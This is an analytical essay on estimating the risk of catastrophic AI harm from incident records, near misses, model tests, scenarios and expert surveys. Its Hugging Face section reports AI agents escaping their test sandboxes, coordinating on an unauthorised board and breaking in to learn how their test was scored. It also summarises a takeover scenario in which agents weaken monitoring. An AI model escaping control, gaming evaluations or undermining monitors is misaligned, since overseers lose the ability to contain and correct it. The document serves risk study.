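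In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They generally expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because companies have to redesign how they work, but they point out that attackers don't have to wait for this. Incident records from before a new capability may therefore understate the risk until defenders catch up, and overstate it if defenders overtake attackers.

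Established methods of risk assessment have the same difficulty. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. The nuclear industry's method of listing possible failures works only if engineers can identify most of them in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this condition doesn't hold for general-purpose AI and find no consensus on the best method.

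### Perrier's threshold model

Another way to justify a heavy tail is to derive it from theory. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a mathematical model and no incident data. In the model, an AI system has a control parameter λ that varies at random. Below a critical value λ_c, the system stays in a safe state and does no damage. Above λ_c, it moves to a new state x, and the damage depends on x.

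Perrier leaves open what λ would measure. It might be computing power, the system's autonomy, or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards.

The tail depends mainly on what happens just past the threshold. Perrier allows two forms:

$$x \approx C(\lambda-\lambda_c)^m \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \approx C(\lambda-\lambda_c)^{-m}.$$

In the first form, damage starts small and grows as λ moves further past the threshold. If m = ½ and the damage equals x, a loss greater than y requires λ to pass the threshold by an amount proportional to y². If large values of λ become exponentially rarer, the chance of such a loss falls as e^(−cy²) for some constant c, which is faster than an exponential. Losses have a power-law tail only if λ has one, so the heavy tail that the model is meant to explain must be assumed in λ.

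In the second form, losses have a heavy tail even if λ follows a bell curve. Damage is unlimited at the threshold and shrinks beyond it. With m = ½, a loss greater than y requires λ to land past the threshold within a distance proportional to 1/y². A bell curve is nearly flat over such a short distance, so the probability of such a loss is also proportional to 1/y², which is a power law with a density exponent of 3.

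But unlimited damage at the threshold is also an assumption, and a strange one for AI. If λ measures capability, the assumption implies that a system slightly past the threshold would do far more harm than one well past it.

Perrier's worked example doesn't have this property. It describes the system by the formula

$$V(x) = x^3-\lambda x,$$

where the system settles at a low point of V. For positive λ, that point is at √(λ/3), which grows smoothly from zero as λ rises. The example therefore belongs to the first form and has no sudden jump at the threshold. For negative λ, where the system should be safe, the formula has no low point at all.

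The main theorem also implies that the chance of a loss greater than y rises as y grows, which is impossible. This is because it sets that chance equal to the chance that λ passes the threshold by a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. If damage occurs only beyond the threshold, the chance of crossing it is still an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe. That bound would be useful for monitoring if researchers could identify and measure such a parameter, but Perrier's model doesn't show that one exists.

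### Does AI catastrophe have a reference class?

Without suitable data or a tested theory, some people argue from other fields. Wars, terrorist attacks and data breaches all have heavy tails, so AI disasters may have them too. This argument is strongest where AI is used in one of those activities. If terrorists use AI to plan bombings, the history of bombings is relevant, although AI may change the pattern. The comparison is a good reason not to trust an average of AI losses so far, but it doesn't supply a value for the tail exponent α.

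Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past events of the same kind (a reference class), a reliable model, or personal judgement. Car insurers have a good reference class, since choosing different data on similar drivers might change their estimates by only about 20 percent. They think human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution contain no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

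Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolation to an unseen catastrophe in one case, a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to much larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works because an asteroid impact is purely physical, and that the method doesn't carry over to other existential risks.

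A reader's comment under the essay pointed out another difference between asteroids and AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody responds, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of making it a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, to be speculative in this sense. In the invented example above, the risk would be speculative if we did not know whether the separate process exists. Their May 2026 essay relies more on the downsides of restricting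 AI and on the balance between attackers and defenders.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) used reference classes to estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070, and got results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on the choices made. Freitas Groff considers this a non-speculative case for concern, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is not negligible. But the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such estimates are unreliable.

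Aryeh Englander raised a better objection in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asks that those policies also help if the risk is high.

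The reference-class argument still holds for extinction and loss of control. It is closely related to the condition that small and large events come from one process, which current AI incidents don't meet. The terrorism case shows that extrapolation can work outside physical systems, but it drew on thousands of deadly attacks. The lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make the risk small. Whether governments should restrict AI before they have such an estimate depends partly on the downsides of restriction and on who should bear the burden of proof, and fitting a tail to incident data can't settle either question.

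The argument applies more strongly to some AI catastrophes than to others. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, identifies biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Natural epidemics provide some evidence about how many people a pathogen can kill, but almost none about how often someone will use AI to engineer one. An analyst could estimate the death toll and the frequency separately, and give the frequency a much wider range.

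The small number of deaths that AI has caused so far is reasonably reassuring about common harms, especially if incidents per use really are falling. It is much less reassuring about a catastrophe with a different cause. In the invented example, 95 percent of ten-year records contain no catastrophe, even though a catastrophe is far more likely than one would estimate from the ordinary incidents.

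### Where the conditions come closer to holding

Robotaxi crashes and cyber losses are better candidates for the terrorism method than AI harm as a whole.

| Condition | Robotaxi crashes | Cyber losses involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| One process | Mostly, for ordinary collisions | Partly, since theft, extortion and outages differ |
| Stationarity | May change with each software version | Weak, since tools and targets change quickly |
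| Independence | Good, except for faults across a fleet | Weak, since many firms share software |
| Complete record | Good for deaths | Partial, since firms may hide losses |
| Stable defence | Good for accidents, weak for hacking | Weak, since both sides adapt |

Robotaxi companies can measure exposure by counting the miles their cars drive. Road deaths are hard to hide, and an ordinary crash in one city has little effect on the chance of a crash elsewhere. An analyst could estimate the crash rate for each software version and use the severity of ordinary road crashes as a starting point. A faulty update or a hack that affected thousands of cars at once would need a separate calculation.

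Cyber losses meet fewer of the conditions, but they have a long history of large events, and insurers already record their severity in money. AI changes how often attackers succeed and how many targets they can reach, but the losses still come from familiar sources such as theft and lost production. Insurers can fit a tail to past losses, test how the estimate changes if attacks become more frequent or α falls, and add scenarios for failures at shared providers. They have modelled outages at the large cloud companies in this way for years.

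## Estimating the risk when no catastrophe is on record

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, defined here as a single event that kills at least 10,000 people. Recorded incidents are a weak basis for estimating the risk of one, because a catastrophe would probably come from a different process. Analysts can still learn something from how long AI has gone without causing a catastrophe, and from near misses, tests of AI models, written scenarios and experts.

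### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{T}.$$

Ten years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 0.3 catastrophes a year, which would mean a 26 percent chance of at least one next year. Lowering the limit to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no catastrophes over the period would be less than 1 in 20. The true rate could also be far below the limit, or zero, so the limit isn't a best estimate.

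The formula requires comparable years, and years of AI use are not comparable because use keeps growing. The analyst can correct for this by counting exposure instead of years. Suppose exposure doubles every year, and call next year's exposure one unit. This year's is then half a unit, last year's a quarter, and so on:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\dots = 1.$$

Total past exposure therefore equals next year's exposure. The upper limit is three catastrophes per unit of exposure, or three next year and six the year after, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

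If exposure grows by a factor of g each year, the limit for next year is 3(g − 1):

| Yearly growth in exposure | Past exposure, in units of next year's | 95% upper limit for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 0.3 catastrophes |
| 50 percent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Doubling | 1 | 3 |
| 4.4-fold | 0.3 | 10 |

The last row uses the estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI use grew nineteenfold from 2023 to 2025, and assumes that the risk per use stays the same. Incidents in that paper's index rose more slowly, nearly fourfold, or about a doubling each year. If the risk of a catastrophe grew at the same rate as ordinary incidents, the limit would be about three.

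The absence of past catastrophes gives even someone who expects one soon little reason to change their mind. If exposure doubles every year, a forecaster who expects an average of one catastrophe next year would have put the chance of none so far at 37 percent, compared with 99 percent for a forecaster who expects an average of 0.01. The record favours the lower forecast by only 2.7 to 1.

The result also depends on what counts as exposure. The risk of an engineered pandemic may depend less on hours of AI use than on how many people want to release a pathogen, and that number may hardly change from year to year. Calendar years would then be the better unit, but only years in which AI could have given such people real help would count. If there have been three such years, the upper limit on the rate is one catastrophe a year.

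### Near misses in reactors and aircraft

There have been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate the risk from them alone, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies events that could have led to one. Analysts in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* rank each event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance of damage to the reactor core given what had already gone wrong. For broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it added at least one in a million. Several of the 2024 precursors were faults in emergency diesel generators. One of them, an oil leak from a failed gasket at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, is listed as lasting 195 days.

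Event trees are a standard way to calculate such odds. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the analyst starts from the event and adds a branch for each safety system or human action that could succeed or fail. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that outcome. In an invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. If the other generator has a 2 percent chance of failing, and staff then have a 5 percent chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.

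Adding up these chances over a record of T years gives an estimated accident rate:

$$\text{rate} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i$$

where p_i is the conditional probability for near miss i. Ten events like the one above in 20 years would give a rate of 1 in 2,000 a year, although no accident happened. The zero-event limit for the same 20 years is 0.15 a year, which is 300 times as high. The lower figure is only right if every route to an accident passes through an event that operators notice and report.

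European aviation authorities use a simpler, two-part score, described in *The common European risk classification scheme* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Assessors first decide what type of accident an occurrence was most likely to become and how many people could have died, based on the aircraft's size and how close it was to populated or high-risk areas. They then judge how close the occurrence came to that accident, using what EASA describes as a model of eight weighted barriers. According to slides from ICAO (2021), the UN's aviation agency, the score measures an occurrence's risk, not its actual outcome. If two full airliners narrowly avoid a collision, the potential loss of life is large even though nobody is hurt.

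### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated how the agents behaved. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

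The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with public models and confirmed that its published software was clean. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but that customer data was not affected.

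None of these accounts mentions a death, so the break-in would not appear in a severity series limited to deadly events. It was still a serious near miss. Booth (2026) argues in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed, and the security alert that led it to them came only on July 19, a week after they had gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems. But Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff shut the attackers out. The agents' aims also limited the damage, though this was luck and not a designed safeguard. Greenblatt found that they most often joined the attack to learn how their test was scored, so they had little reason to destroy anything.

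For a break-in like this to kill many people through critical systems, the agents would also have had to target a system that people's lives depend on, gain control of it, and cause damage before the defenders stopped them. Backups such as manual operation would then have had to fail. If each of these four steps has a 1 to 30 percent chance, multiplying them puts the chance of all four happening between 1 in 100 million and about 1 in 120.

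Even that range may be too narrow, because the four steps are not independent. Agents that can get past one company's defences may well get past another's, and an attack that disables a hospital's computers may also disable its backups. Multiplying the separate odds would then understate the overall chance.

METR and Redwood's investigation can't narrow the range much because, as Greenblatt explains, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise from its scope. The NRC can use a detailed model of each plant, but nothing comparable exists for AI agents and the companies they might attack.

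In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes a different route to disaster, in which agents take over an AI company from the inside. In this scenario, the agents first establish a hidden, lasting presence on the company's computers, then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, and governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems.

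Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating on tests known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to establish a hidden presence within six months and that this could plausibly lead to a takeover, but gives no odds for the later steps. Someone who finds those steps very unlikely could agree with Cotra about the incident and still put the risk of a takeover far below 50 percent.

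The record of near misses is also incomplete. OpenAI later found that agents had been leaving each other messages on a message board since May. One of its teams had noticed some of this activity late that month, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. A rise in recorded near misses could therefore mean that companies are looking harder for them.

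### Forecasting a model's rarest behaviour

Companies usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions a day. A behaviour too rare to show up in the tests may still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the AI company Anthropic, uses extreme-value theory to forecast such behaviours from the test results.

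A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses nearly every time may occasionally get a harmful answer. The method begins by measuring that chance for each test query, which gives useful data even if every answer in an ordinary test would have been harmless:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test query produces the behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
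3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger set of queries.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases would shrink it to about −1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

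Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries. For harmful chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their test sizes, some with only 100 queries, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for forecasts from a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores.

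The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time and the log-normal 72 percent.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that gave it more power or kept it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points when none of the test prompts had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

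Many unlikely answers can add up. If query i has a probability p_i of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of n queries does is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce it.

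This extrapolation is better justified than one from AI incident records because the researchers control the process. The same model answers all the queries, and the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. In real use, attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and people find uses that nobody tested. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and their largest simulated deployments had only 500,000 queries.

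The formula for the total risk also treats the answers as independent. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours, so the chance of many runs going wrong together was much higher than if the runs had been independent.

As with an engineered pandemic, a harmful answer leads to harm only if someone wants to hurt others, can act on the answer, and gains something from it that they could not have found elsewhere. Jones and colleagues' method can help estimate the chance that a model gives such an answer, but estimating the later steps requires evidence from outside the model. Multiple-choice answers are even less direct evidence of harm, since a model may act differently when it has real tools.

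### Scenarios with a rate and a loss

Insurers often estimate losses with a compound Poisson model, which combines how often events happen with how much damage each one does. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply it to AI. The total loss up to time t is

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where N(t) is the number of events and Z_i is the loss from event i. In the basic version, events arrive independently at a constant rate λ, and all losses come from the same distribution. The average total loss is then λt times the average loss per event, and the chance of at least one event with a loss of x or more is

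$$1-e^{-\lambda t\,P(Z\ge x)}.$$

If a kind of attack happens once every 200 years on average and each one has a 10 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is about 1 in 2,000.

The shape of the loss distribution can matter as much as the rate. Carpenter and colleagues mention the exponential distribution as one of the simplest cases, but it has a light tail. If the average event kills 5,000 people, the chance that an event kills at least 50,000 is 1 in 22,000 under an exponential distribution and 1 in 145 under a power law with an α of 2.4.

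With no catastrophes on record, the analyst has to get both inputs from other sources. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose to keep moving events out of the last group. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and loss for each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process.

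American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the time of day and the wind, so each insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the area. The passage quoted by Carpenter and colleagues covers only losses, so an analyst would still need to estimate how often such an attack would happen.

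The underwriter has to estimate that rate for the whole class of similar attacks, because the chance of an exact scenario, such as a bomb on one corner at 11 o'clock on one Tuesday, is practically zero. If the classes overlap, adding their rates counts some events twice.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. One good reason is that people who spend weeks making a story convincing may come to think it likely. Writers who know they will have to defend a probability may also avoid strange ideas, which the process needs most. Carpenter and colleagues think detailed scenarios can reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because an underwriter may find that a frightening story requires many unlikely steps.

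The main weakness is that the total includes only the scenarios somebody has thought of. Adding a scenario usually raises the total, so an estimate based on three scenarios is likely to be lower than one based on 30, whatever the true risk is. The rates are also judgements. Near misses and tests of models can inform them, but putting them into a precise formula doesn't make them more accurate.

### Asking experts

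In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk that AI could pose between late 2025 and late 2030. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

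For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five grades of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These were the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of top-grade harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
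|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of top-grade harm. With practical safeguards, only five, including environmental harm and inequality, had a chance above 10 percent, but all 24 had a chance of at least 5 percent.

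These figures are chances of reaching the top grade of harm, which does not require mass death. On the scale that MIT FutureTech published, that grade covers more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of at least $100 billion, a total surveillance state, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest grade that any of those harms reached. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported a 20 percent chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The chance of a million deaths must be lower than the published figure, unless the experts thought no other kind of harm could reach the top grade.

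The harm doesn't have to come from a single event either. The question was how likely each level of harm was over five years. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A risk that caused $20 billion of damage every year would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The figures therefore can't be used directly as the probability that a single event exceeds a given level of harm.

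The published figures are means, so a few very worried experts can pull them up. Suppose eight members of a panel give a probability of 2 percent and two give 90 percent. The mean is about 20 percent and the median is 2 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 6 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the choice of average could matter a lot. A companion paper about how companies respond to AI risks, *Unmitigated?* (2026), uses medians, but it combines the top two grades, so its figures don't show the median for the top grade alone.

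The 95 percent intervals come from a bootstrap over the experts, so they measure how much the mean might change with another sample of similar people, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Some had nominated themselves, and all rated only their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records do.

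Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for much larger disasters. One tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, and neither measures the chance of an event that kills 10,000 or a million people.

Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 of the risks had a 10 percent chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one top-grade outcome would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the chance that at least one would happen.

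The survey is most useful for comparing risks and learning what worries experts. Someone who needs a probability for a tail estimate should ask about deaths and dollars separately, specify a single event, and publish the median and the spread as well as the mean. Including questions that resolve within a year would help show whose judgement to trust.

### Combining the estimates and reporting them

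The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods. They describe one framework for estimating risk as ranges instead of single probabilities and documenting the assumptions behind each range. A tail estimate for AI should also be a range with documented assumptions.

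It is better to use each method for a separate purpose than to average all the results, because the methods measure different things. A fitted tail covers ordinary incidents, and scenarios cover processes that have not yet caused a large loss. Near misses, tests of models and expert judgement help to set the rates for the scenarios. The zero-event limit is a check on the total.

If the processes are independent and don't overlap, their rates add up. For processes numbered j, the chance of at least one event of size x or more in t years is

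$$1-\exp\Big(-t\sum_j \lambda_j\,P(Z_j\ge x)\Big).$$

The analyst should repeat this for several event sizes and for every tail model the data can't rule out. Clauset and Woodard's estimates of the probability of an attack as large as 9/11 ranged from 11 to 35 percent depending on the model, a range that a single average would have hidden.

A short report could look like this. All the numbers in it are invented.

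| Item | Specimen entry (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that a single cyberattack involving AI will kill at least 100, 10,000 or 1 million people worldwide in 2027? |
| Counting rule | Investigators name an AI system as one of the causes. Linked attacks on the same day count as one event. |
| Record | 80 deadly attacks, the worst with 25 deaths. About 20 more expected in 2027. |
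| Tail models | Power laws starting at one death, with α from 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Scenario | AI agents disable power or hospital systems across a region. Rate: between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 a year, based on near misses and expert judgement. |
| Deaths if the scenario happens | 50% chance of at least 100, 5% of at least 10,000, 0.1% of at least 1 million |
| **At least 100 deaths** | **1 in 190 to 1 in 24** |
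| **At least 10,000 deaths** | **1 in 38,000 to 1 in 950** |
| **At least 1 million deaths** | **1 in 2 million to 1 in 50,000** |
| Zero-event check | Exposure is doubling yearly, so the limit for 10,000 deaths is three events in 2027. This doesn't narrow the range. |
| Not included | Pathogens, military use, and any scenario that nobody has proposed |
| Would raise the estimate | AI agents gain control of equipment at a hospital or power company |
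| Would lower the estimate | Hospitals and power companies keep running by hand in realistic, unannounced tests |

The upper figure for 10,000 deaths uses the heaviest tail and the highest scenario rate. Ordinary attacks contribute 20 × 10,000^−1.4, or about 0.00005, and the scenario adds 1/50 × 5 percent, or 0.001. The total is about 1 in 950.

Showing the parts of the estimate separately helps readers see which evidence would be worth collecting. For 100 deaths, ordinary attacks account for between 76 and 95 percent of the estimated risk, so a longer record would improve the estimate. For 10,000 deaths, the scenario accounts for about 95 percent at both ends of the range, and its rate is uncertain by a factor of 40. Testing whether hospitals can work without their computers would improve that estimate more than recording another hundred ordinary attacks.
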